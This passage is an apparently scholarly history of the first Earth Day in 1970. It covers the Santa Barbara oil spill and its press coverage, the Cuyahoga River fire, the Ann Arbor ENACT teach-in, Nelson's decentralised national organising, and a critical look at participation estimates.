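Molotch and Marilyn Lester then studied how much of this reached the rest of the country. For *Accidental News* (1975), they used the Santa Barbara *News-Press*, which ran 860 stories on the spill in two years, as a record of what had happened. They randomly sampled 195 occurrences from it and looked for each one in nineteen other newspapers. On average, each paper covered 7.7 percent of them. The *New York Times* reported 11 of the 22 sampled occurrences up to 21 February 1969, but none of the 60 between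 December 1969 and the end of 1970. The papers covered the president more reliably than anyone else, and covered federal officials and businessmen more reliably than conservationists or local politicians.

The average would look low for almost any local story, since a hometown paper prints a lot that is of little interest elsewhere. The study also left out television. The sharp fall over time is more telling. By the spring of 1970 the *Times* seems to have lost interest in events in Santa Barbara, even as the spill was becoming a national symbol.

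Molotch and Lester thought that accidents give outsiders an unusual opening. Powerful people plan most of what makes the news, such as speeches and press conferences, to suit themselves, but they can't do that with a blowout. For a few weeks after the spill, Union Oil and the government had to answer questions that other people chose.

### The Cuyahoga River fire

On 22 June 1969 an oil slick caught fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio. It burned for less than half an hour and did about $50,000 of damage to two railway bridges. One Cleveland newspaper ran a short story on an inside page, and the other printed only a photograph of a damaged bridge. Many accounts now say that the fire shocked the nation and led to the Clean Water Act of 1972.

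Accounts of the 1969 Cuyahoga River fire often add that the river had burned before with little national notice and that *Time* magazine illustrated the fire with an old photograph. Stradling and Stradling (2008) checked both claims in *Perceptions of the Burning River*. The river had caught fire at least nine times before, beginning perhaps in 1868. Two of those fires made national news, one in 1883 that blew up tanks at a Standard Oil refinery and one in 1912 that killed five men, but reporters treated them like any other deadly or expensive fire. The *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed nothing about the fires of 1936 and 1948.

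Photographers arrived too late to capture the 1969 Cuyahoga River fire, and in August *Time* ran a picture of a tugboat surrounded by flames that dated from a much larger fire in November 1952. The caption did not say so, and it isn't clear whether the editors knew. An unusual number of people saw the picture because, according to the Science History Institute's *The Myth of the Cuyahoga River Fire*, the issue's cover story was about Senator Edward Kennedy, who had driven off a bridge in an accident that killed a young woman.

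Cleveland voters had already approved $100 million in 1968 to clean up the water, and river fires had become rarer since the early 1950s. Almost none of the many letters the mayor received around Earth Day mentioned the fire. People wrote about smoky air and about Lake Erie, where they wanted to swim. The letters came from the Cleveland area, so *Time* readers elsewhere may have been more alarmed, but it seems unlikely that the fire brought many Clevelanders to Earth Day. *National Geographic* didn't feature the river until December 1970. Much of the fire's fame came after the movement had grown, and probably because of that growth.

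### When an accident widens a movement

The two printings of the 1952 picture of the burning river come close to a natural experiment. Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* put it on the front page in 1952, and hardly anyone outside Ohio took notice. Seventeen years later a national magazine printed it with a story about pollution, and it became famous. In 1952 people saw a burning river as a threat to business. An editorial that week raised concerns about fire insurance and about ship owners who might moor elsewhere for the winter. By 1969 *Silent Spring* and the campaigns against smog and sewage had taught people to see one dirty river as part of a national problem.

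An accident seems to draw people into a movement only if they already have a category for it. It also needs images that spread widely, which most software failures, including the AI incidents of 2026, do not produce. It helps if people can name a culprit. Union Oil's name was on the platform, whereas Cleveland and the state of Ohio spent the summer of 1969 blaming each other for the river. Organisers also have to offer people something to do while they are still angry, as Get Oil Out did almost at once with a petition and a boycott.

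The smog at Donora, Pennsylvania, lacked these advantages. In late October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped fumes from a zinc works and a steel mill over the town for several days. About twenty people died and thousands fell ill, a far worse human toll than Santa Barbara's. Newspapers across the country reported the deaths and federal health officials investigated, but no national movement followed. People were used to smoke as part of steady work, and photographs of smog mostly show grey. American Steel & Wire, which ran both plants, could blame the weather. No organisation was ready to connect Donora with smoky towns elsewhere.

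Donora also depended on the company that was poisoning it. Cleveland, in its way, depended on its polluters too, since about 42 percent of its workers had manufacturing jobs in 1950. After the river fire of 1948, the city's Chamber of Commerce formed a committee to prevent more fires, headed by Gifford Hood, the president of American Steel & Wire. Stradling and Stradling argue that the river began to look shocking only as fewer Clevelanders made their living beside it. Molotch and Lester mention a nerve-gas leak in Utah that got less coverage in the local press than in some distant papers, apparently because the local economy relied on the Defense Department. Santa Barbara did not depend on Union Oil in this way. This independence probably belongs on the list of conditions, and it may matter more than the pictures.

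The comparison with Donora can't show which condition was decisive, because nearly everything differed between the two cases, including the number of homes with a television. Santa Barbara will also meet any list of conditions drawn from Santa Barbara, so the match is weak evidence. The two Cleveland fires are better evidence because the river and even the photograph were the same, but the response they help explain was a short magazine item, not a movement.

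Molotch's prediction in 2010 fits the idea that timing matters more than size. An oil well in the Gulf of Mexico was then releasing far more oil than Union Oil's well ever had, but he expected the spill to change less. He thought there had been almost a religious awakening about the environment in the late 1960s, and that this could happen only once.

### What followed before April 1970

The government halted drilling in the channel after the spill, then allowed it to resume. The local alliance lasted longer than the halt. For the first anniversary, students, environmentalists and business leaders formed the January 28 Committee, whose papers are in the Online Archive of California. *Corporate versus Community Power (2019)* finds that the county later had surprising success in restricting oil development, and credits lasting organisation and state laws that gave residents a say, as well as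 the protests.

The spill's national effect is harder to isolate. Scientific American counts the spill among the influences on the National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, and on Earth Day itself. But the Sierra Club was growing quickly before 1969, and Congress had been passing pollution laws for several years. The spill made an existing concern more urgent and gave campaigners an example they did not have to explain.

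The spill may have done the same for Gaylord Nelson, who visited Santa Barbara in August 1969. Many accounts say he thought of a national teach-in on the environment on the way home. Others emphasize the antiwar teach-ins he was copying and his long search for a way to make politicians take the environment seriously. These explanations are compatible. Kennedy's 1963 tour had failed to put conservation on the national political agenda, and after the spill Nelson had better reason to think a second attempt would work.

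## The University of Michigan teach-in of March 1970

The teach-in, the format Nelson wanted to copy, began at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in the spring of 1965. Professors who opposed the Vietnam War had planned to cancel their classes for a day but settled for lectures and debates that ran through the night. A university can more easily discipline staff for refusing to teach than for teaching extra hours.

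The teach-in may have suited pollution even better than it suited the war. Few people can work out for themselves what car exhaust does to the lungs, but having it explained rarely moves them to act. A teach-in could put a biologist and a folk singer on the same stage. It also didn't require people to agree on anything beforehand, so a governor or a chemical company could take part without endorsing a demand. In an essay for the history blog Process, Rome says that the antiwar teach-ins had pushed students and faculty to think more clearly and then to act. Nelson thought an environmental teach-in would be even more likely to lead to action.

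### ENACT and its money

In the autumn of 1969 a small study group at Michigan, mostly graduate students in the environmental sciences, began planning a teach-in. They called themselves Environmental Action for Survival, or ENACT. By late November they had nearly 200 members, according to a newsletter quoted in Dempsey's *Reflecting on Earth Day 1970 in Michigan*.

ENACT said the idea for a teach-in arose almost simultaneously in Ann Arbor and in Nelson's office. Glenn (2009), in *Turbulent Origins of Ann Arbor's First Earth Day*, agrees that the students were already at work when they heard of Nelson's plan. This is hard to confirm because Nelson announced his plan in September, and Michigan in the World's *Formation of ENACT at University of Michigan* dates the group's official formation to October. Doug Scott, one of ENACT's two chairmen, had also worked for Nelson. Still, a few other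 campuses held environmental events as early as December, so students elsewhere seem to have needed little encouragement from Washington.

Scott studied forestry and his co-chairman, David Allan, studied zoology. The university gave them fellowships to work on the teach-in full time. Students of law, medicine and public health joined the committees, but the first steering committee had fourteen men and one woman, Sue Harding. Elizabeth Grant, who later ran community relations, recalled that the men never invited her to the bar. Ecology Center's *Earth Day 1970* says that others had neglected community relations before Grant took it on, and that she said she ended up with the job because she had complained.

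The students raised more money than they could use. In November 1969 the treasurer, Art Hanson, drew up a budget of $43,100. The University of Michigan's *A World of Good* says the organisers raised more than $50,000, and Glenn puts the total at $70,000. The university gave $5,000, and so did Dow Chemical, whose recruiters antiwar students had been picketing. Ford and the power company Detroit Edison also contributed. Left-wing students were furious that ENACT accepted money from known polluters. ENACT kept the money but was prepared to criticise the donors. It ended with a surplus, so it could have done without Dow's gift, but nobody could have been sure of that in the autumn.

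ENACT also sold buttons reading "Give Earth a Chance", a play on John Lennon's "Give Peace a Chance". The students printed their telephone number on the rim, and orders for thousands came from far outside Ann Arbor. ENACT held its teach-in from 11 to 14 March because Michigan's exams fell around 22 April, the date Nelson's committee had chosen for the national teach-in. A leaflet now at The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, presented the Ann Arbor event as a prototype for the national one.

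### Four days in March

The programme had more than 125 events. At the opening rally in the university's basketball arena, people paid fifty cents to hear Nelson, Barry Commoner, Governor William Milliken, the singer Gordon Lightfoot and the cast of the musical *Hair*. Other speakers that week included Senator Edmund Muskie and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. A House subcommittee came to Ann Arbor and heard students testify about their environmental research. One group asked people to pledge publicly to have no more than two children.

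On the first day about 1,000 people gathered on the main lawn to put a 1959 Ford sedan on trial. The Michigan Daily (1970), the student newspaper, listed the charges, which included murdering the American public, discriminating against the poor and "crossing state lines to pollute". The last was a joke about the recent conspiracy trial in Chicago, where the government had accused antiwar leaders of crossing state lines to start a riot. A witness named Dr. Sigmund Ford testified that American men needed cars to feel virile. The judge read *Auto Racing* through most of the evidence and then convicted a dozen activists of conspiring against the car. The crowd took over the trial, found the car guilty and smashed it with sledgehammers.

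George Coling, a public health student on the steering committee, later told Smithsonian magazine that smashing a car was "quite elitist" because people need some way to get around (*When Michigan Students Put the Car on Trial*). The man who donated the Ford had just bought a new car. That afternoon, about 200 people dumped non-returnable cans on the lawn of the local Coca-Cola bottler, argued with the staff about returnable bottles, and then picked up the cans.

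ENACT had a separate programme for the town. The Ann Arbor News article *Data On Environmental Problems Offered At 'Ecology House'* (1970) describes an information centre that opened at the local YM-YWCA a week before the teach-in. It was for mothers waiting while their children took classes, and the women who staffed it would look up answers and post them to anyone who asked. The plans also included a school fair, a workshop for teachers, a walk along the Huron River and a town meeting at which the mayor and the local congressman would respond to the speakers. Organisers asked churches for sermons on the environment. Most of the main events had a table with the addresses of officials to write to.

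The usual attendance figure is 50,000, which Glenn calls an estimate without saying who made it. The University of Michigan School for Environment and Sustainability's *Original Earth Day organizers come together 50 years later* places all 50,000 in the arena, which must be a mistake. The Michigan Daily reported just over 13,000 at the opening rally, and Glenn adds 3,000 who listened to loudspeakers in the parking lot. If the published counts for the four best-documented crowds are right, the other 120 or so events would have needed between 220 and 270 people each to reach 50,000. That is possible, since organisers remember turning people away from some sessions. But the university had about 35,000 students, and many people must have gone to several events, so 50,000 is better read as a count of admissions than of individuals.

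Whatever the true number, the opening rally alone drew roughly as many people as belonged to the whole Sierra Club in 1960.

### Disputes on the spot

Students for a Democratic Society, the best-known radical student organisation, handed out a fake programme at the opening rally and heckled the speakers. James Shapiro, a young Harvard geneticist who had recently helped isolate a gene, told the crowd that some people wanted to divert their attention from the war and hunger. He called for a socialist revolution and got some of the most vigorous applause of the four days, according to The Nation's *Teach-in On The Environment*. Milliken proposed a "clean earth corps" that would pay students a small amount to work on pollution, and got no response.

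Shapiro had come with a group of radical scientists from Boston. Goldner and Fox (1970) explain in *SftP at Ann Arbor* that they wanted to bring politics into an industry-funded programme that, in their view, avoided the causes of pollution. People applauded Shapiro, but only 40 came to the group's own meeting for scientists and engineers.

The money doesn't seem to have bought Dow gentle treatment. Its president, Ted Doan, spoke on a panel at a local high school with Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, and Murray Bookchin, a radical writer on ecology. Students performed plays against Dow outside, and The Michigan Daily says Doan and Reuther got the worst of the heckling. When someone asked about Dow herbicides that the military was reportedly using in Vietnam, Doan turned to Reuther and asked whether car workers would stop making cars that polluted. He was evading the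 question, but his own was a reasonable one for a Michigan audience. Glenn says Doan stood his ground and won some grudging respect.

ENACT's leaders were moderates. "These people are Republicans," a political science professor told The Nation, and Scott said he had been born one. Stephen Sporn, who belonged to Students for a Democratic Society, called himself the steering committee's "token" radical. Most of the committee thought a panel on the war's effects on Vietnam's environment would alienate the public. The committee quarrelled over the panel but eventually held it.

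Glenn argues that these radical additions made the teach-in a landmark because the more provocative events drew the most press and the biggest audiences. But press coverage is weak evidence of influence. Television showed the car being smashed more than anything else, and few viewers can have learned much about exhaust from that. The radicals did widen the range of questions speakers had to answer.

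The sharpest criticism came from Black students. Law student Edwin Fabre spoke for the Black Action Movement, a coalition of Black student groups, in an unscheduled speech at the teach-in's opening rally. He said Black students were generally boycotting the teach-in, which he called a "new toy" that helped white students ignore how few Black students Michigan had. Black students made up about 3 percent of the student body. The movement wanted 10 percent by 1973–74, and the administration had offered about 5.5 percent.

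Five days after the teach-in ended, the university's governing board adopted 10 percent as a goal. The Michigan Daily reported that the Black Action Movement's leaders rejected the resolution as inadequate, and a strike followed. On 27 March the university's president, Robben Fleming, promised funding to reach at least 10 percent, according to a photograph caption in the University of Michigan Library's *Black Action Movement* (1970). The movement had asked for a specific number from a board that could grant it, while ENACT neither had nor wanted a comparable demand.

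Members of ENACT told The Michigan Daily afterwards that they had wanted to make people aware that a crisis existed and that something should be done, rather than to propose action or settle any issues. The paper's *Questions unresolved following five-day environmental teach-in* (1970) shows how many questions remained open. Speakers had blamed pollution on corporations, capitalism, the frontier ethic and every American. Nelson wanted the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on the environment, Nader wanted companies to pay for research out of their profits, and a state legislator thought that taxes and the cost of living might have to rise by 10 percent.

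Education was a sensible goal for a first event, though the strikers achieved something more definite that month. A demand specific enough to win would have driven away some of the people ENACT most wanted to attend. Doan and Reuther, for example, could not have agreed on one about cars or herbicides. But with education as its goal, ENACT could measure its success only by counting the audience.

### What later organisers took from Ann Arbor

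The national committee began sending a description of the Ann Arbor event to people who asked how to organise their own. James Swan, a folk singer on the steering committee, helped with twenty-two other teach-ins before 22 April, and other ENACT members did similar work. They could show new organisers that a mixed programme would fill halls, that a stunt would attract news coverage, and that politicians were eager to speak. Scott told The Nation that more politicians had asked to speak than ENACT could accommodate.

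Several of the organisers made careers in environmental work. Scott lobbied for the Wilderness Society and the Sierra Club and helped pass the Alaska lands act of 1980, which more than doubled the size of the national park system. Hanson led an international institute on sustainable development, and Allan became acting dean of Michigan's School of Natural Resources. According to Smithsonian magazine, the teach-in helped shape some of these lives, and running it must have been good training. But Scott, Allan and Hanson were already graduate students in the school when they began organising it, so they would probably have gone into related work anyway.

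There is less evidence about courses. Michigan in the World's *Earth Day Protests and Commemorations* finds that the School of Natural Resources had been transformed by 1980, but it attributes this to a whole decade of activism. Rome reports that some student groups elsewhere pressed for curriculum changes after Earth Day.

### Why start on campuses?

The older conservation clubs relied on volunteers with jobs and families. Students had more free time, and the two chairmen at Michigan also had fellowships. The university had lecture halls, an arena, and experts within walking distance. Public health students ran a series of panels that began in late February, and The Michigan Daily advertised the dean of their school as one of the speakers. Above all, people in Ann Arbor already knew how to run a protest. More than 5,000 had attended another teach-in on the war in September 1969, weeks before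 ENACT formed.

Few campuses had all of this. Michigan was a large, well-connected university in a state with many big companies, so ENACT's budget was a poor guide to what students at a small college could raise.

Students are also a narrow base of support, as antiwar activists at Michigan had already found. Ann Arbor News' *Dow Chemical Recruiter Triggers U-M Teach-In* (1967) quotes Alfred Conrad, a law professor, telling an earlier teach-in that opponents of the war had "confined our opinions to intellectual groups" and had not convinced most people. ENACT drew a wider audience, which The Nation reported included elderly people, high school pupils, union leaders and Boy Scouts. But scientists' wives made up most of the staff of the information centre in town, and many of the townspeople it reached probably resembled the educated families who had been campaigning against smog. The boycott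 by Black students was a clearer failure to broaden support, and a better programme for townspeople would not have prevented it.

Many of ENACT's leaders were about to graduate and leave Ann Arbor, so they used the leftover money to found the Ecology Center, which still exists. In its first months the centre joined ENACT in a clean-up of the Huron River. The University of Michigan's *Building an Environmental Community* records that nearly 250 volunteers, about one for every fifty people at the opening rally, collected about 400 cubic yards of trash along 21.5 miles in chilly weather on 16 May. The Boy Scouts, the Sierra Club, a watershed council and the Jaycees, a civic club for young businessmen, also took part. Members of these groups were less likely than students to leave town.

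## How Earth Day was organised, and what happened on 22 April 1970

The students in Ann Arbor had six months to prepare, the support of their university and more money than they could spend. Nelson's national office had perhaps two or three times as much money for the whole country, and its organisers began visiting colleges only in January 1970.

### From Seattle to Washington

Nelson announced the national teach-in on 20 September 1969, at a meeting of the Washington Environmental Council in Seattle. He said young people had changed the country's priorities on Vietnam and civil rights, and he was convinced they could show the same concern for the environment. Letters began reaching his office almost as soon as the first wire story appeared. *A Grassroots Movement*, a history on the website Gaylord Nelson, Founder of Earth Day, reports that although he had proposed an event for colleges,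 many letters came from schoolchildren, teachers, churches and community groups.

Nelson was a Democrat, so he asked Paul "Pete" McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, to be his co-chair. Pruitt (2020), in *How the First Earth Day Was Born From 1960s Counterculture*, describes McCloskey as a committed environmentalist who opposed the Vietnam War but was otherwise conservative. Nelson had voted against funds for the war, so neither co-chair supported it. Sidney Howe, president of the Conservation Foundation, joined them at the head of a steering committee that also included scientists and student leaders.

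On 11 November Nelson's office announced the date and a cumbersome title, the "National Teach-In on the Crisis of the Environment", according to Snopes. The staff had looked for a week that fell after the spring holidays and before final exams, when the weather was likely to be good. They chose a Wednesday because more students would be on campus in the middle of the week, as the U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day* explains. The date happened to be Lenin's birthday, and several elected officials, encouraged by the anti-communist John Birch Society, wondered aloud whether this was a coincidence. Nelson replied that it was also the birthday of Saint Francis of Assisi, whom he called the first environmentalist. (Nobody knows exactly when Francis was born.)

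Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old former president of the Stanford student body, was in his first semester at Harvard's school of government. He had grown up beside a paper mill in Washington State that stank for miles and killed fish in the Columbia River. He recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day gave birth to environmental movement* (2020) that he flew to Washington, D.C., for a fifteen-minute courtesy call on Nelson and stayed more than two hours. He went home with permission to organise Boston. A few days later Nelson's chief of staff phoned and asked him to drop out and organise the United States. By December he was national coordinator of Environmental Teach-In, Inc., a non-profit company that Nelson had set up to keep the event independent of his Senate office.

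Hayes hired people in their twenties who had worked in the civil rights movement, the Mexican-American rights movement and Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign. Only one of them had any environmental experience, as Rome says in *The History of Earth Day* (Curwood, 2026). *A Grassroots Movement* names seven core staff members, but Pollstar puts Hayes's national staff at 85. The larger number probably includes volunteers, since the office paid only a few people and paid them poorly.

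### Money and a new name

The early pledges were $25,000 from the Conservation Foundation, $15,000 from Nelson himself, and $2,000 each from the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions (Lewis 1990, *The Spirit of the First Earth Day*). Lewis puts the office's total budget at about $190,000, but *A Grassroots Movement* puts it at $124,000, and neither account explains the difference.

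The national organisers also refused cheques from companies including Standard Oil, Monsanto and Procter and Gamble, according to Daily Kos (2014). A political blog post from 44 years later is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible because a small office that might have to criticise oil and chemical companies would not want their money. ENACT had taken Dow's gift and lost some goodwill on the left.

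In January Hayes sent regional organisers to the colleges. They came back after a week or two and told him it was like running into "a brick wall", because activist students did not care about the subject. The staff then went through the letters that Nelson's speeches had prompted. Most were from women between 25 and 35, usually college-educated mothers of young children, who wanted to know how they could help. Much the same people had been donating baby teeth to science and campaigning against smog.

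Hayes told this story fifty years later, and it can't be the whole truth about campuses, because ENACT was already well under way at the time he describes and at least 1,500 colleges eventually held events. His organisers may have called on students who were busy running antiwar protests and missed the ones studying forestry or public health.

The staff thought "teach-in" sounded too academic for the people who were writing to them. They asked Julian Koenig, an advertising writer, for alternatives, and "Earth Day" was on his list. Nelson did not object to dropping the name he had chosen. The new name first appeared on 18 January 1970 in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. In BackStory's *Earth Day at 50* (2020), Hayes said the advertisement cost about half the organisers' money, presumably meaning what they had in the bank at the time.

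The advertisement began, "A disease has infected our country," and listed smog in Yosemite, garbage in the Hudson and DDT in food. It named man as the carrier. This was convenient for organisers who wanted everybody to come, because it accused no particular company, party or industry.

Lewis says that contributions began arriving immediately and that the television networks took notice. But by February funds were so low that Nelson considered closing the office. He thought Earth Day would succeed without it because so many people were already planning their own events.

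### Why the office set no demands

Nelson had earlier asked Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, how a senator could run a nationwide demonstration. Dutton drew up a plan that resembled an election campaign. Nelson would pick potential organisers at 40 institutions. The office would vet student volunteers, write a platform and position papers, and provide standard curricula for the teach-ins. The plan also included an official song, poster and documentary, and a team of publicity specialists who cared more about press coverage than about what people said at the local meetings.

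Nelson accepted much of Dutton's advice about fundraising and running an office, but he rejected central control. He encouraged Americans to mark the day "in any way they want". The national office did not call a main march or ask anyone to endorse a common demand. Local people decided what counted as an environmental issue, so a committee could spend the day on a sewage works, a proposed highway, population growth or the Vietnam War.

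The staff in Washington answered letters, sent out packets of project ideas and published a newsletter called *Action: April 22*, which reported what people in different towns were planning. This gave readers ideas to copy and showed them they were not alone. By spring the mailing list had about 60,000 names, more than two-thirds of the Sierra Club's membership, although being on the list did not require joining or paying dues.

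The organisers chose this design on principle, but probably also out of necessity. According to Rome's first chapter, on Macmillan's *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, the 1963 March on Washington came after nine years of civil rights protests. Environmental campaigners had no similar history of joint protest and no national organisation that could fill buses with marchers. Hayes hoped at best to match a typical antiwar rally. On the day, about 5,000 people marched to the Washington Monument, according to POV's *Marching on Washington*. The organisers would surely have drawn more people if they had put all their effort into a march there, but a modest march in the capital would have become the main story, and reporters would have compared it with the huge antiwar crowds of the previous autumn.

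The arrangement was also very cheap for the national office, which by the lower budget figure spent about ten dollars per event. Local people raised the rest of the money, as ENACT had.

Letting people set their own agenda may also have reduced opposition, since opponents had no bill to lobby against and no leader's programme to attack. Some conservatives still objected. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society, called public spending on the environment "unnecessary and harmful". A company president in Milwaukee refused to donate because he suspected that militants were involved. But *April 22, 1970*, on the same Nelson website, finds that such doubts never turned into full-scale opposition. Businessmen and anti-communists took part in the day alongside members of the New Left.

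The drawback was that millions of people turned out without agreeing on what they wanted. Some wanted laws against pollution, some wanted companies to pay for the damage they did, and others wanted Americans to buy less. Rome acknowledges this in *The Genius of Earth Day* but thinks it did little harm, because no single law or change of habits could have dealt with every problem people raised. That is true, but a movement can have many goals and still put one first. A congressman could praise clean water on Earth Day and go back to Washington without promising to vote for any law. According to Lewis, many politicians borrowed prepared speeches from Nelson and the national office instead of writing their own.

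Anyone could also use the Earth Day name. *Seventeen* magazine bought a full page in the *New York Times* to salute its young readers. Hayes's staff wanted "more than a day of fruitless talking", but they couldn't stop a town from picking up litter for an afternoon and ignoring the local factory's pollution.

Nelson and others did a good deal of organising for Earth Day, though he later said modestly, "It organized itself." One of the others was Rozanne Weissman, who worked in public relations for the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' organisation. She heard about the plan in October 1969 and sent a memo to the editors of the association's state journals, then secured an interview with Nelson and sent them that too. The journals carried the interview and lesson suggestions to hundreds of thousands of teachers. The Pennsylvania association published ten tips for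 planning a teach-in and urged teachers to cover the deadly smog of 1948 at Donora. Schools became the most common place for events, though Nelson had not planned for them. Decentralised organising worked partly because teachers already had an organisation, a mailing list and classrooms full of pupils.

### Philadelphia's bargain with business

Local organisers also made their own decisions about money. In Philadelphia, graduate students and recent graduates of the University of Pennsylvania planned an Earth Week and made a decision about corporate gifts that the national office probably would not have made.

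*Exquisite Irony* is Furia's own account of his work as project director. He had just finished degrees in law and city planning, and would be paid only if he could raise his own salary. He went to the Philadelphia Gas Works, which was selling natural gas as a clean alternative to coal and oil and so stood to gain if people worried about dirty air. After a few minutes' discussion, its general manager gave him $10,000.

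Later an anonymous caller told the committee that the Chamber of Commerce was collecting $50,000 for a newspaper supplement in which local businesses would defend their environmental record and cast doubt on the committee's motives. Furia and the committee's chairman, Austan Librach, went to the bank where the Chamber was meeting and told about thirty businessmen that the supplement would backfire. They proposed that the Chamber give the money to Earth Week instead. Companies that contributed would have to disclose what they were putting into the air and water, and the committee would go on publicising pollution. About a week later the Chamber offered $30,000.

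Furia's story is almost too good to trust, and he is its hero. His figures also don't match a CBS report that he quotes, which said business supplied 30 percent of a $30,000 budget, or $9,000. He describes at least $40,000. But the CBS correspondent confirmed the main point, that the organisers were delighted to be using companies' money to publicise those companies' pollution. This served the organisers better than simply accepting or refusing a gift, but it depended on the Chamber fearing the committee more than the committee feared the Chamber, so a small group in a town with one large employer could hardly have tried it.

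### New York, Madison and the schools

New York's event was the largest, and it needed the city government's help. Marilyn Laurie, a young mother of two, persuaded Mayor John Lindsay to close Fifth Avenue to cars, according to SEJ's *Earth Day Turns 40, Having Spawned Environmental Movement* (2010). For two hours, the avenue was open only to pedestrians from 14th Street to 59th Street. One group dragged a net full of dead fish along it and shouted "This could be you!" at passers-by. In Union Square, Lindsay spoke from a raised platform with the actors Paul Newman and Ali MacGraw.

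Kluger (2020), in *How People Across the U.S. Celebrated the First Earth Day*, describes booths in the square on air pollution, population control and cleaner cities. Elsewhere in the city, college students washed the windows of subway trains when they stopped at stations. Con Edison, the power company, had such a poor reputation that it locked its doors and posted guards, but nobody attacked it. New Yorkers showed they could do without cars on one avenue for two hours, which was probably the clearest demand anyone made there. The crowd's location was more important, because the main television networks, news agencies and newsmagazines had their headquarters in New York. Hayes thought their editors had only to look out of the window to see that something large was happening.

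In Madison, Wisconsin, the city and the university devoted the whole week to the environment. On 22 April people met at Picnic Point at 4:45 a.m. to greet the sunrise. They heard a Sanskrit invocation and read aloud from the Bible, Thoreau and Rachel Carson. Dozens of workshops covered topics such as food additives and cancer, local land use, and changes in the climate caused by pollution. Walter Blaedel, a university chemist, led one about Madison's sewerage district. Graduate students wrote a pamphlet on what households could do, and Girl Scouts delivered 40,000 copies around the city. Madison's organisers relied more on local experts than New York's did and asked for much more specific actions, though mainly from householders.

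School programmes were usually smaller and more practical. In Denver, where the thin air makes car exhaust worse, high school pupils rode bicycles to the state capitol to protest against cars. Pupils from a Brooklyn high school cleaned beaches, and Boston schoolchildren collected cans and bottles from vacant lots. Many pupils formed their own groups, such as Student League Opposing Pollution (SLOP) and Youth Uncovering Crud (YUK). The Denver pupils at least took their complaint to the seat of the state legislature, whereas the Boston clean-up did not require bottle manufacturers to do anything.

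Even the two best-known organisers gave different speeches that day. In Denver, Nelson said the environment included hunger and decaying cities, and complained that the government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on the Vietnam War instead. Hayes told the crowd in Washington that Americans would still be killing the planet if the war ended tomorrow.

### How many people took part

The number of events is better supported than the number of people who took part. There were more than 12,000 events and more than 35,000 speakers. Rome usually breaks the events down into about 1,500 at colleges, 10,000 at schools and several hundred at community venues, which would mean that about five in six took place in schools. Congress did not meet, and two-thirds of its members, Republicans as well as Democrats, spoke at events. NBC's *Today* programme gave the subject ten hours of airtime.

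Lewis reports that 80 percent of Earth Day observances were in urban areas, where nearly three-quarters of Americans then lived. Rural areas therefore held somewhat less than their share, though Hayes has said that Earth Day reached every village and crossroads in America.

Nearly every account says that 20 million Americans participated. Hayes credits the estimate to the wire services but doesn't explain how they arrived at it. He also calls it "revealed wisdom". Nelson helped to spread the figure by speaking of 20 million demonstrators. Rome has been inconsistent. He wrote only of "millions" in his essay for Process, and a press release about his work, the University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* (2020), attributes the 20 million to "some estimates". But in 2026 he told Curwood that 20 million people had attended, which he put at about an eighth of the population. In fact, 20 million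 was just under a tenth of the country's 205 million people.

The National Education Association estimated that 10 million pupils took part, which would be half the total of 20 million. If so, the other 10 million must have attended roughly 2,000 events at colleges and community venues, an average of 5,000 at each. The opening rally in Ann Arbor, one of the most successful campus gatherings of that spring, drew about 13,000 people into the arena. The average small college or town park is very unlikely to have drawn more than a third as many.

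The estimate for schools also has problems. Ten million pupils in 10,000 schools is 1,000 per school, about twice the size of the average American public school at the time. The association said that nearly every school district took part, which would mean that far more than 10,000 schools held events, since there were around 18,000 districts. Either the number of schools is too low or the number of pupils is too high. The association had promoted the day to its members, so it had some reason to estimate high.

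Estimates of individual crowds are no more consistent. Kluger reports at least 100,000 people passing through Union Square, Pruitt puts 250,000 on Fifth Avenue, and a photograph caption on the page that reprints Rome's postscript gives about a million for New York City. The closed stretch of Fifth Avenue was a little over two miles long and about 30 metres wide between buildings. A crowd of 250,000 standing there at once would have put more than two people on each square metre, though that many could have passed along it in two hours. A million people could not have fitted there at once.

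EBSCO reports that 200,000 people gathered on the National Mall in Washington for Earth Day 1970. Rome gives the same number for the twentieth-anniversary rally at the Capitol in 1990, so someone may have confused the two events.

Several million people probably took part, most of them at school. The total could have been 20 million if many small events went unrecorded, but that figure is too uncertain to base an argument on. Many participants had not chosen to be there. A pupil whose class went to an assembly and a woman who had spent three months organising a march each count as one participant in the total.

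### What the older clubs did

The Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and the other conservation clubs did not organise Earth Day. Bunk says there were no big environmental groups to support it. Most of the clubs still worked only on wildlife and wilderness. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had begun suing over pollution, was little more than a handful of lawyers and scientists.

Hayes remembered asking the president of the Audubon Society for support and getting the reply, "What the hell does clean air have to do with birds?" He has told the story more than once, sometimes without naming the man, and it suits his view that Earth Day united causes that had ignored each other. Still, the remark is surprising from the head of a bird society eight years after *Silent Spring*. Several leaders of the older clubs later said that the surge of interest in 1970 surprised them, so they probably had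 not been working to produce it.

The Conservation Foundation was the important exception. It was a research organisation without a large membership, but it had money and experienced staff. Its $25,000 was more than half of the early pledges that Lewis lists by donor, and it came when the office had almost no other money. Howe, its president, helped lead the steering committee. Byron Kennard, who worked with grassroots groups for the foundation, also took part and later called the day sacred in his memory.

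Club members could help local committees that needed speakers. The Sierra Club and the Audubon Society found new audiences for their old arguments about land and wildlife, and they began to take up pollution as well. They gained more from the event than they gave to it. Their earlier work was still relevant, since Nelson himself had come to the environment through conservation and began worrying about dirty water because it spoiled fishing and canoeing in Wisconsin.

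### Organising as training

Rome argues that the most important thing about Earth Day was the planning. He interviewed dozens of local organisers and noticed that many were still working on environmental problems decades later. Some ran government agencies, while others defended rivers or promoted green building. He came to think that organising the event had trained them.

According to Rome, the training worked because Nelson left so much undecided. Each local committee had to decide what counted as an environmental issue and whether to advance an agenda or attract as many people as possible. It also had to decide whether to invite local speakers or famous outsiders, whose money to accept, and how to deal with the antiwar and civil rights movements. Any of these questions could split a committee, as they nearly did in Ann Arbor. Rome compares the organisers to small-business owners, who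 are responsible for everything, rather than franchise managers, who carry out somebody else's plan. By April they had contacts, practice and a sense of purpose that they could use again.

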